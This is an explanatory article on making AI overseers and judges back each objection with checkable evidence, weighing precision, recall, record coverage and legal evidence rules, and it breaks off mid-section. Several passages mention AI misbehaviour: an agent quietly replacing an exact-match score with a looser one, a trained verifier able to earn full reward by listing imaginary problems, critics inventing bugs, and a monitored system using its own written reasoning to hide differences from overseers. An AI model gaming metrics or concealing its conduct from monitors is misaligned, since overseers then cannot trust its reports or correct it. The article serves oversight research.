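# Requiring AI Overseers to Ground Every Objection in Cited Evidence

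## What it means to bind an AI overseer to cited evidence

An AI overseer is an AI model that reviews what another system produces or does and reports what is wrong with it. It acts as a judge when it returns a verdict, such as accept or reject, and as a critic when it lists faults. Most overseers are large language models, the same technology that produced the work they review. Companies use them to review code, moderate content and check compliance. Developers also use them in training, where an overseer's score shapes what a model learns.

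The reason for using AI overseers is mostly volume. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) points out that expert annotators need substantial effort to cover a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose 91% in teams that had taken up AI heavily. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, only 16% of the company's code changes used to receive substantive comments, compared with 54% now that AI reviews nearly every change.

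An AI overseer's objection is a claim that a particular part of the work under review is wrong or harmful. Many of these objections turn out to be baseless. Checking a baseless objection takes someone's time, and a system that automatically revises its work in response can introduce a fault where there was none. One proposed remedy is a citation rule, under which an objection counts only if it points to evidence that someone else can check.

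### The cost of a second floor

In one case, used as an example throughout, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. Human annotators later marked this reply as contradicting its source.

Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the reply in three separate runs, and it found nothing wrong each time. This is unsurprising because the reply is fluent and careful and declines to guess. When they also showed the same judge the three passages, it flagged the reply and quoted passage 1, which gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $400 or $500.

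This experiment changed what the judge could see, whereas a citation rule requires the judge to point to evidence for each objection. Under free-form judgment, an overseer may object on any ground without citing evidence. A free-form judge might have called the reply evasive, or complained that building costs are common knowledge. Either objection could be fair, but a second reader would have nothing to look up, whereas they could confirm the price range in passage 1 in seconds.

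Free-form overseers also object when they cannot confirm that the work is sound. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the reviews were not labelled by restaurant, the overseer's stated reason in about 60% of wrongful rejections was that it could not tie the evidence to the restaurant. A citation rule would exclude such objections, because a missing confirmation is not evidence of a fault.

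Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the idea a formal shape. A critique of an answer *a* to a question *q* consists of a claim and a *witness* *w*, something that lets a verifier test the claim by examining only a small part of the answer. The verifier *V* has a limited budget *B* of effort and returns one of three results:

Check<sub>V</sub>(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

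The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, so an upheld witness proves the answer wrong. If no critic produces one, the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong. In the second-floor case, the witness is the quoted price range. Some subjects, such as matters of taste, have few witnesses or none.

Part of the appeal is that a specific objection should be easier to check than a whole piece of work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on 32 people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. On school mathematics questions, participants were right 66% of the time when answering unaided, 83% when criticising two existing answers and 91% when weighing two existing critiques. Much of the improvement comes from having more earlier work to draw on. Across five tests, weighing critiques was zero to four percentage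 points more accurate than a majority vote among critics at equal total effort.

### What an objection can cite

The easiest evidence for an overseer to cite is the text it is reviewing. A quotation proves that the text contains those words, and two quotations can prove that it contradicts itself. Quotations from the text cannot show that it misreports something outside it, as with the second-floor reply, which is consistent throughout. An accurate quotation can also accompany a baseless objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics attacked correct programs by tracing the real code and getting its steps wrong, though they almost never invented an objection on a different set of puzzles.

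Source material is whatever the reviewed text was supposed to be faithful to, such as the three passages or the article behind a summary. It can prove that the text contradicts its source, but not that the source is true. If building prices have doubled since passage 1 was written, the quotation still refutes the assistant's claim about the passages, but it would mislead the homeowner about current prices. To confirm that a statement has no basis in the source, a checker has to read the whole source.

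A written rule settles what counts as a fault. For example, whether a price per square foot adequately answers a question about average cost depends on the assistant's instructions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports what can happen without such a standard, in small and admittedly contrived tests. One function used the wrong interpolation method, but all five AI reviews complained about a sorting assumption instead and declared the function correct. An overseer also needs to cite facts, because the text of a rule never proves that anyone broke it and gives no grounds for objecting to a harm its drafters did not foresee.

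Outside documents, such as statutes, research papers or earlier patents, can expose an error that the reviewed text shares with its own source. But the overseer has to find these documents, and models are apt to make them up. In *PatRe* (2026), models playing patent examiners often invented citations when they could rely only on their internal knowledge. Even a real document can be wrong or may not apply. In a handful of cases in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a registry entry was mistaken, and AI reviewers mostly trusted it and made a false accusation. As *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) explains, whether a court decision backs a legal claim can depend on analogy, precedent or the scope of the ruling.

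The strongest evidence is a test that anyone can rerun. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, requires a runnable test for every issue. (No such test could be written for the second-floor reply, except a program that searches the passages for dollar signs.) A failing test proves that a program behaves in a certain way on a certain input, but not that the behaviour is a fault or that it matters. Shen and colleagues studied 55 software patches that had been marked wrong by strengthened tests and a later recheck. For 32 of them, they found that the original request may not have required what the failing test checks. In *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had ten models search 20 code repositories for bugs. A panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a real input, confirmed about 85% of the findings, but fewer than 9% matched anything the maintainers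 fixed over the following 18 months.

### Four strengths of the rule

Citation rules differ in how much they enforce, and the weakest only ask for citations. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and told the judge to cite one for each complaint, which by itself reduced false alarms somewhat. But if nobody checks the citations, a judge can cite a passage that doesn't exist, such as passage 4 when there are only three.

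A program can easily catch invented quotations by searching for the quoted words, but a judge can still quote a genuine but irrelevant sentence, such as a remark in passage 2 about building permits.

To catch that, someone must check whether the cited passage supports the claim. A passage supports a claim when a fair reading of it shows that the claim is true. This takes judgment even in the toy case. The annotators held that a price per square foot refutes the reply, but a stricter reader could object that the total can't be calculated without the floor area. Stricter checking can also cause more false alarms. When the AI checkers in *Is this Citation on Point?* received a prompt that grounded them in the cited pages, they caught more of the hard bad citations, but the share of good citations they wrongly flagged rose by 1 to 25 percentage points.

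*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) built such a check into training. Its verifier read mathematical proofs, listed the problems and gave a score, and it was rewarded for matching an expert's score. It could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing imaginary problems. The researchers therefore added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether each reported problem exists and justifies the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with scoring accuracy unchanged. The meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so they probably overstate the improvement.

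In the strictest version of this requirement, the system drops objections that fail the check. *TestJack* downgrades a finding without a test to an informational note. The pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) deletes a reported error from the bug report if the error turns out not to be real. Anthropic has its review agents verify bugs before posting them, and reports that engineers mark under 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings may be higher, because engineers who ignore a bad comment leave it unmarked.

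None of this establishes that a citation is faithful, meaning that the cited evidence led the model to its claim and was not found afterwards. Faithfulness has little bearing on whether the reply was wrong, since the price range refutes the reply however the judge found it, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses citations to learn how the overseer reasons.

### Counting right and wrong objections

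Suppose a body of work contains 20 real faults, and two overseers review it with these (invented) results:

| | Free-form judgment | Citation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | 30 | 14 |
| Correct objections | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 14 | 2 |
| Precision | 16 of 30 (53%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Recall | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

A false alarm is an objection to something sound. Precision is the share of objections that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that the overseer finds. Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. An overseer can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by reporting almost nothing, though Kumar and colleagues warn that an overseer that reports so little protects nothing.

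The record is the material the overseer may cite, and coverage is the share of real faults for which the record contains evidence. If the record contains evidence of 15 of the 20 faults, coverage is 75%, and no overseer under a strictly enforced rule can exceed 75% recall. A harm among the other five is an unrecorded harm. Coverage depends on what the overseer is shown. For example, the judge's record held no evidence of the fault when it had seen only the second-floor reply, but it did once the judge had seen three more passages.

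Real figures can be as lopsided as the invented ones. *ProofPatch* (2026) examined 143 graduate-level mathematical statements translated into a formal language, looking for unfaithful translations. An AI judge flagged 78, correctly in 40 cases. With machine-checked evidence, eight were flagged, seven of them correctly. Precision rose from 51% to 88%, but 33 fewer unfaithful translations were found.

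Such counts also depend on the answer key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers re-examined 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges and found that 22 were real errors of a kind the key did not list. Two were mistakes in the key, and one was unclear.

### How trained critics came to invent problems

The trade-off between finding faults and inventing them became prominent in June 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and then ranked competing critiques of the damaged code, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that people would rank highly. The critic did well in one respect, catching more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

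The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to hit the real bug and more likely to include a fake one, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Training reduced the rate of invented bugs compared with ordinary ChatGPT, but it stayed far above the human rate, and McAleese and colleagues call it "still quite high". To address this, they had the system draft 28 critiques and choose the one with the highest sum of predicted human rating and a bonus for each passage of code it highlighted. A larger bonus made critiques more thorough but less accurate, and they did not know what size of bonus was best. Contractors who edited the critic's drafts caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

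CriticGPT attached its comments to quotations from the code, so it already followed the mildest kind of citation rule, using the evidence that proves least. One comment accurately quoted a line that opens a file for reading, but its objection was only a quibble that somebody might want to write to the file.

Later reviewers got better evidence and a stricter standard for speaking up. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor, which can search the whole code base and run code. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, choosing findings to maximise

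P(correct) × C<sub>saved</sub> − C<sub>human verification</sub> − P(incorrect) × C<sub>false alarm</sub>

where each C is a cost: the damage a true finding averts, the effort of checking it, and the harm done by a false one. OpenAI now runs the reviewer on every internal code change, and authors respond to 52.7% of its comments by changing the code.

In the code reviews that Shen and colleagues ran in November 2026, invented objections had become a smaller problem than missed faults. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could write and run their own tests, reviewed patches chosen because they had passed a standard benchmark. The models rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches and accepted it in 290 of 495 reviews of incorrect ones.

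## Why a citation rule might help, and what it must cost

In the code reviews of November 2026, AI reviewers missed many more faults than they invented. A rule that discards objections will tend to add to the misses, so it needs a good defence. The usual defence is that an objection without evidence is worth only as much as the reader's trust in the overseer, whereas anyone can check an objection that cites evidence. Baseless objections should fail the check more often than sound ones, so the rule filters them out, and the citations leave a trail that auditors can follow later. This defence assumes that the harm left some evidence in the record.

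### Checks and trails

If an overseer only says that the second-floor reply is wrong, the reader needs to know how often that overseer is right about such replies, and in many cases nobody has measured this. Once the overseer quotes passage 1, its track record hardly matters, because the price range contradicts the reply even if the overseer is wrong nine times out of ten.

But if another model decides whether the quotation supports the objection, the reader must still trust a model. *PRIME* (2026) describes an agent that may report a conclusion only after gathering the required evidence. When a language model judged the textual evidence on 240 tasks, the agent still reached unsupported conclusions at a rate of 4.6%, because the evidence requirement cannot correct a wrong judgment once the system has accepted it as evidence. Requiring a second, agreeing judgment cut the rate to 0.8%, but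 added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly reduced the amount of useful, supported work. Checks therefore reduce the reader's dependence on a single model's judgment but don't eliminate it.

An audit trail can also help people find where a reviewer's errors arise. *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI system that reviews scientific papers, keeps a log of what it found and links each point in its review to log entries. Two people audited 120 of these points. The cited entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, and 84.2% of the points passed both tests. Typically, the system had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table or added an explanation that the paper never gave. The auditors could see from the log that the errors came mainly from the note-taking, which they could not have learned from a list of verdicts alone.

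A trail of cited evidence is useless if nobody follows it, and hospitals offer a discouraging precedent. The inspector general of the US health department traced how hospitals responded to a set of harms to hospitalised Medicare patients. The resulting report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that the hospitals investigated few of the harms they had captured, and even fewer led to improvements.

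### The rule as a filter

An example with invented figures can help test the claim that the rule filters out baseless objections. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Under free-form judgment, it flags 80 of the harmful answers and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Its recall is 80%, but only 31% of its objections are correct.

Adding a citation rule raises precision to 58% and lowers recall to 50%. Coverage is 70%, so the record contains evidence for 56 of the 80 true objections. The overseer finds this evidence and the checker accepts it in 90% of those cases, which leaves about 50 true objections. Of the 180 false objections, 20%, or 36, survive because their citations look good enough.

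The rule has removed 144 false alarms and about 30 true objections, so it is an improvement only if a miss does less than about 4.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for an overseer that checks documentation style, but it is hard to believe for one that looks for leaked medical files.

In general, let *t* and *f* be the numbers of true and false objections under free-form judgment, *c* the coverage, *s* the share of recorded true objections that survive the rule, and *r* the share of false objections that survive. The rule pays when

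C<sub>miss</sub> / C<sub>false alarm</sub> < *f*(1 − *r*) / [*t*(1 − *cs*)]

The top of the right-hand side is the number of false alarms removed, and the bottom is the number of true objections lost. Changing only the coverage gives:

| Coverage | True objections kept (of 80) | Precision | Recall | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 67% | 72% | 18 |
| 90% | 65 | 64% | 65% | 9.5 |
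| 70% | 50 | 58% | 50% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 36 | 50% | 36% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 14 | 29% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 4 | 9% | 4% | 1.9 |

The same 36 false objections survive in every row, so precision falls along with coverage. Below about 22% coverage, true objections survive less often than false ones (*cs* < *r*), so the rule lowers precision as well as recall and is never the best choice. Ignoring the overseer altogether is better than acting on all 260 objections if a miss is less than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm (180 ÷ 80). At 20% coverage, the rule beats free-form judgment only if a miss is less than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that case ignoring the overseer is better still.

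In practice, some filters remove mostly good objections. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a more structured prompt cut one model's total objections to machine learning papers from 131 to 69 but its false objections only from 12 to 9, so a larger share of its objections were false.

Low coverage is less damaging when almost no false objections get through. *ProofPatch* also tested its machine-checked evidence on a larger set of 1,527 formal statements, mostly textbook exercises. On the strictest reading, the evidence flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly. Yet it found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful translations, depending on how strictly one reads it, whereas a free-form AI judge found 87%. Most of the faulty statements were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which no test of the formal statement alone can reveal.

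The rule also helps less when the overseer is already precise. The code reviewers of November 2026 correctly rejected a patch 205 times and wrongly rejected one 27 times. With the example's survival rates and 70% coverage, their break-even ratio would be about 0.3, so a false alarm would have to be more than three times as bad as a miss for the rule to help. This estimate is probably too harsh on the rule, since those reviewers could run tests, which gave them evidence for many of their rejections. But even if 90% of their true objections survived, the ratio would be only about 1, so a false alarm would still have to be about as bad as a miss.

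Whether only 20% of false objections would survive depends on how the rule is enforced. When Kumar and colleagues merely asked for citations, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, so about 86% of them survived. Recall fell by only half a percentage point. Applied to the example, the same proportions would raise precision only from 31% to 34%.

A separate verification step does not guarantee much more. *MEvince* (2026) identifies attack techniques from written reports about malware, and its verifier checks each identification against the document. The verifier removed 25 false identifications and three true ones. That is an improvement unless a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, but precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384. In one case the system had labelled a data theft as a transfer over an unusual protocol, citing a sentence that mentioned no protocol.

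A stricter evidence requirement can reduce false support but leave more claims unsettled. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in scientific papers, settled 84.7% of claims under a lenient requirement, with a false-support rate of 10.4%. Under its standard requirement, it settled 77.6%, with a false-support rate of 6.8%.

The share of true objections that survive a citation rule also depends on whether the overseer can find the evidence. In long-running work by AI agents, the evidence for one decision may be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted such material into linked groups of actions and results, each with a pointer to its source. Eight models then looked for consequential decisions that the user might want to check, such as quietly replacing an exact-match score with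 a looser one. In most settings, the models identified more of these decisions and located the evidence better with the sorted material than with the raw material. Better organisation can therefore recover some of the true objections that a citation rule would otherwise exclude, without adding anything to the record.

A citation rule is hard to apply to omissions, because there is no passage to quote. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor for studies that estimate the effects of policies. The auditor checks whether a study reports enough evidence for each of its assumptions, and abstains when it cannot retrieve a relevant passage. The researchers planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short invented study. The auditor caught eight, and in the three cases it missed, the researchers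 had deleted the section that should have contained the evidence. The same model caught all 11 when it read the full text, one assumption at a time, with no retrieval step. Neither version raised a false alarm on the original study, so here the requirement reduced detection with no visible benefit. On 26 real economics papers, the auditor abstained on about 40% of assessments. A workable rule has to let an overseer cite something else for an omission, such as a documented search of the whole text that found nothing.

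The filter model doesn't account for how an overseer may behave differently once it knows the rule. The overseer might search harder for evidence, which would help, or focus on trivial faults that are easy to cite.

### What silence is worth

Under a strict rule, most work ends up with no surviving objection, and this is weaker reassurance than a lack of objections without the rule. In the example, about 914 of the 1,000 answers have no surviving objection under the rule, and 5.4% of those are harmful. The free-form overseer raised no objection to 740 answers, and only 2.7% of those are harmful.

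Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much reassurance a record with no sign of harm can give. Let *p* be the probability of harm before anyone looks, and suppose the record contains no false entries. Then

P(harm | no entry) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. At 70% coverage, 30 harmful answers and all 900 sound ones leave no entry, so an answer with no entry has a 3.2% chance of being harmful (30 out of 930), down from 10%. At 5% coverage, 95 harmful answers leave no entry, and the chance falls only to 9.5%. An empty record is then still evidence of safety, but too weak to act on.

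Real coverage can be low even where people try to keep good records. HHS OIG reported in 2012 that hospitals had failed to capture 86% of harm events, and in 2025 that they had missed 49%. With a 10% prior, an empty record would have lowered the chance of harm to 8.7% at the earlier rate and 5.2% at the later one. The gaps were also systematic, since staff often did not count an event as harm or said that recording that kind of event was not standard practice. An average coverage of 50% may therefore include some kinds of harm that are almost always recorded and others that never are, so the calculation has to be done separately for each kind.

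The formula also assumes that someone has searched the record properly. If the overseer overlooks a tenth of the evidence, the 3.2% becomes 3.9%. Sound answers can leave suspicious-looking entries too, so an empty record is evidence that an answer is sound only if harmful answers leave such entries more often.

Courts have a similar principle. The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* explains that a missing entry can help prove that something did not happen if it would normally have been recorded, as when a missing receipt suggests that no sale took place.

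More generally, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis can lower its probability. Their proof concerns someone who doesn't know how many good arguments exist. It assumes that more good arguments would make the hypothesis more probable and would also make this person more likely to have found one. It also assumes that the search result bears on the hypothesis only as evidence of how many good arguments there are.

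They also raise an objection to their own result. Someone who has found no argument for a claim may have found none against it either, and counting only one of these failures is selective. A citation rule invites this mistake because it directs the overseer to look for evidence of harm but not of soundness. Suppose the assistant had replied that a second floor costs $150 per square foot, and the three passages discussed only building permits. No passage would contradict or confirm the figure, so under the rule the overseer would raise no objection, even though the reply had no support.

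Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes the idea that absence matters only when evidence was likely. Brewer points out that geologists who study the distant past reason from missing evidence even though they rarely expect evidence to survive, and argues that the absence gives them a useful starting point for investigating related hypotheses. This suggests that a sensible response to an empty log is to ask whether logging was switched on and whether it records events of that kind, though asking does not make 9.5% any safer.

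### What no overseer can recover

A more capable overseer can't make up for a poor record, and Kumar and colleagues use the second-floor reply to explain why. The assistant could give the same reply, word for word, in two situations. In the first, the retrieved passages contain nothing about cost, and the reply is correct. In the second, passage 1 gives the price range, and the reply is wrong. A judge that sees only the reply can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to give the same verdict in both, and that verdict will be wrong in one of them.

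Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this as a lemma. Let *P* be the map from situations to what an overseer perceives, and suppose its verdict is a function *g* of what it perceives. If *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*′), then *g*(*P*(*x*)) = *g*(*P*(*x*′)). The proof is one line long and holds for any *g*, however complex.

Information theory has a version that allows for chance, called the data-processing inequality. If the true situation *W* affects the verdict *V* only through the input *X*, then

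I(*W*; *V*) ≤ I(*W*; *X*)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the input can lose information about the situation but cannot create any.

The inequality still holds when a judge has background knowledge, though that knowledge can improve its guess. Because building costs are widely published, a judge might flag the reply. It would be right more often than not if retrieved passages usually contain prices, but it would wrongly fault the assistant whenever they don't. Such guessing achieved little on a set of 1,100 claims, where Kumar and colleagues' best judge without the source document did worse than their weakest judge with it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

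The inequality sets a ceiling but does not show how close a real judge will come to it. Kumar and colleagues did not estimate any information quantities for their judges. Their attempts to predict results for individual items from such quantities failed or found nothing. The argument is much more useful for ruling out a remedy than for forecasting.

It also rules out some other remedies. Mahran proves that an extra monitor adds to what the monitors can jointly distinguish only if it can tell apart two situations that every existing monitor confuses. Five overseers reading the same incomplete log may correct each other's mistakes by voting, but they cannot discover a harm that the log doesn't reflect, whereas a monitor with a different source might. This matters especially when the system under review writes part of its own record. In Mahran's analysis, a system that controls one channel,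 such as its written reasoning, can hide only differences that the other channels also fail to show, provided that the overseer compares the channels.

By the same reasoning, the filter example was generous in assuming that the free-form overseer spots unrecorded harms as often as recorded ones, 80% of the time. If its input contains no trace of an unrecorded harm, the overseer should flag such an answer no more often than a sound one, which is 20% of the time. It would then make 62 true objections instead of 80, and the citation rule would remove only about 12 of them. The break-even ratio would rise from 4.9 to about 12. How much is lost under the rule therefore depends largely on what an overseer can notice but not cite. This may include, for example, a run of small oddities in an agent's behaviour, none of which proves anything alone. If there are few such things, the rule gives up little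 that free-form judgment could have supplied.

### Whether a record can answer the question

It would help to know in advance which questions a record can settle. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report from July, proposes an evidentiary-adequacy criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled system or whether a human could have intervened. A record meets the criterion if some procedure could reliably determine the answer from its contents. Janssen argues that the record must therefore contain a typing, which assigns events to the categories the question uses, such as protected data. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one message drew on another, or that a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

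In Janssen's main example, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log records a read and a message, both permitted. Even a complete, untampered log of actions can't establish whether information from the documents reached the desk, because it doesn't record where the message's content came from. A record that traced the content and marked which side of the barrier each agent was on could establish this in principle.

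Janssen considers the criterion necessary but not sufficient, writing that it "buys legibility, not truthfulness", since a record can have the right structure and still be incomplete or false. The criterion does not cover fairness, robustness or other properties that depend on a pattern of behaviour. It also doesn't cover what happens inside a model, or what a person copies from one screen to another, unless someone has arranged to record it.

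The argument for the criterion is weaker than its formal language suggests. Janssen defines a basic log as one without typing or relations, then shows that four questions depend on them, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if real logs already contain this information, and proposes an experiment to test this. Three expert panels would answer the same questions, each using a different record: a plain action log, a log that also traces information sources, or a fully typed record. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July report gives no results. For now, the criterion works best as a checklist for estimating coverage one question at a time, before anyone relies on an overseer's lack of objections.

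### Discarding or setting aside

Janssen allows that a record without typing or relations can still raise a suspicion. A strict citation rule discards such suspicions. The alternative is to put uncited objections in a separate, clearly labelled queue for someone to examine. In the filter example, this queue would contain about 174 objections, of which about 30 (17%) are true. That is much lower than the 58% in the main queue, but still better than picking answers at random, which would find a harmful one 10% of the time.

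An ideal reader can never do worse with uncited objections labelled than with them deleted. In decision theory, garbling a set of signals means adding noise to it or leaving things out. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) restates the classic result that garbling cannot reduce the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the idea to several AI agents and concludes that no way of combining their reports can outperform having all the information they hold. Deleting the uncited objections is a garbling of the labelled list. An ideal reader of the labelled list could ignore the "uncited" label whenever it was unhelpful, or ignore every objection that carried it.

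The argument for deleting them therefore has to rest on the limits of real readers, who have little time and may be persuaded by a confident but baseless objection. It also has to rest on the limits of automatic systems, if they revise work in response to whatever they receive.

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, compared the two designs in a related task, extracting figures from reports of prostate cancer trials. In a strict variant, the system kept a figure only if a verifier could reproduce it from the cited page. Of the figures this removed, 53% were correct, because the verifier could not tell a missing figure from one it had failed to find. The researchers therefore kept such figures, marked them as unconfirmed and sent them to a review queue, along with any on which the system's two extraction agents disagreed. The queue held 15.6% of all table cells and 40%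 of the errors, and 27% of the cells in it were wrong. If reviewers corrected every error in the cells they checked, reviewing the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells at random.

Reviewers will probably judge uncited objections less accurately, because they have no page number to show them where to look. If they treat the second queue exactly like the first, reading all 174 objections undoes the citation rule, and is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio as before. The second queue is useful only if its false alarms do less harm, for example because its objections never block a release or trigger an automatic revision. If each false alarm there were a quarter as bad as usual, and reviewers confirmed half of the true objections, reading the queue would be worthwhile once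 a miss was about 2.4 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm.

Evidence can also supplement free-form judgment without filtering it. When *ProofPatch* let only its strictest evidence overrule the AI judge, seven verdicts changed, five of them for the better. This approach preserves the judge's recall but leaves most of its false alarms uncorrected.

An organisation that keeps uncited objections in a second queue, instead of deleting them, can also learn from a sample of them, even if it can't read them all. If reviewers investigate 50 randomly chosen objections from the queue in the example, they should find eight or nine that are true. From that they can estimate how many real harms the rule is screening out and whether coverage is anywhere near the 70% they had assumed.

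## What courts have learned from requiring proof

The filter example held survival rates fixed, so it left out how people change their behaviour once only certain evidence counts. Legal history has many examples of this, because courts have worked under such rules for centuries. Courts rarely learn for certain who was guilty, so nobody can calculate a legal system's precision or recall. But judges and historians can describe how officials got round a demanding rule and which harms went unpunished under it.

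### Objections, witnesses and experts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, control what evidence a federal court may consider. Under Rule 103, as given in Indiana University's *Rule 103. Rulings on Evidence*, a party can challenge the admission of evidence on appeal only if it objected in time and stated the specific ground, unless the ground was obvious from the context. The law firm Goldstein & Orr cites a 1980 appeal in which "I will object to that" was not enough. Stating the ground lets the judge correct the mistake and the other side respond. An objection such as "the reply contradicts passage 1" would meet this requirement, but "the second-floor reply is wrong" would not.

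Rule 103 is less strict than a citation rule, because the lawyer must name a ground for an objection but need not prove it at that point. It also lets a party whose evidence the judge excludes describe that evidence for the record in an "offer of proof", so a higher court can see what the trial court left out, much as a second queue preserves uncited objections. According to The Evidence Code's *FRE 103 Rulings on Evidence*, a court may also act on a plain error affecting a substantial right even if nobody preserved an objection to it.

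Rule 602 requires witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. Indiana University's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* adds that the witness's own testimony can establish this knowledge. A nurse who saw a patient fall can therefore add the fall to the record by testifying about it, even if nobody wrote it down. An AI overseer can't do this, because it has usually seen only documents and logs. A committee comment in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge* calls expert witnesses the only exception to the firsthand knowledge requirement. An overseer is in much the same position as an expert, because it draws conclusions from material that others produced.

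Rule 702 governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, it has required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court's "Gatekeeping" Responsibility* lists them: the testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

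In *General Electric v. Joiner*, decided in 1997, the Supreme Court considered what happens when an expert cites real evidence that doesn't support the conclusion. Robert Joiner, who had small-cell lung cancer, said that exposure to industrial chemicals called PCBs at work had promoted it. His experts relied partly on four studies of disease in groups of people. According to the official summary on FindLaw, two of the studies stopped short of suggesting a link between PCBs and lung cancer in the workers they covered. The third study involved a particular mineral oil, and the fourth involved workers exposed to many other possible carcinogens.

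All four studies were real, unlike the cases that AI models sometimes invent, so a search for fake citations would have found nothing wrong. The Court still upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion when only the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare assertion, connects it to the data. ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* summarises the ruling as allowing a judge to find "too great an analytical gap" between data and opinion. An overseer would leave the same kind of gap if it objected to the second-floor reply by quoting a remark about building permits.

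Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, argued that scientists can legitimately reach a conclusion by weighing all the evidence together, even if no single study proves it. This is a serious argument against checking citations one at a time. Four weak signs of a fault may together justify an objection that none of them justifies alone, and a checker who rejects each sign separately will miss this. But an expert or an overseer can also use many weak citations to disguise a hunch, so they need to explain how the citations together support the conclusion.

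Courts did not consistently enforce the requirement that expert opinions rest on sufficient facts, even after it was added to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in 2000. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts a warning to the rule's drafters that federal courts were ignoring it. Many courts had let the jury decide how much an opinion's poor basis mattered, instead of first deciding whether the jury should hear the opinion. Enforcement also depended on who was objecting. D. Michael Risinger, in *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost theirs to the prosecution's. An organisation that adopts a citation rule should therefore measure how its checkers apply it, including whether they are equally strict with everyone.

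### Producing evidence and persuading

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties that lawyers treat separately. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence that a reasonable person could find the point true. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever makes the final decision, which a party can fail to do even after meeting the burden of production.

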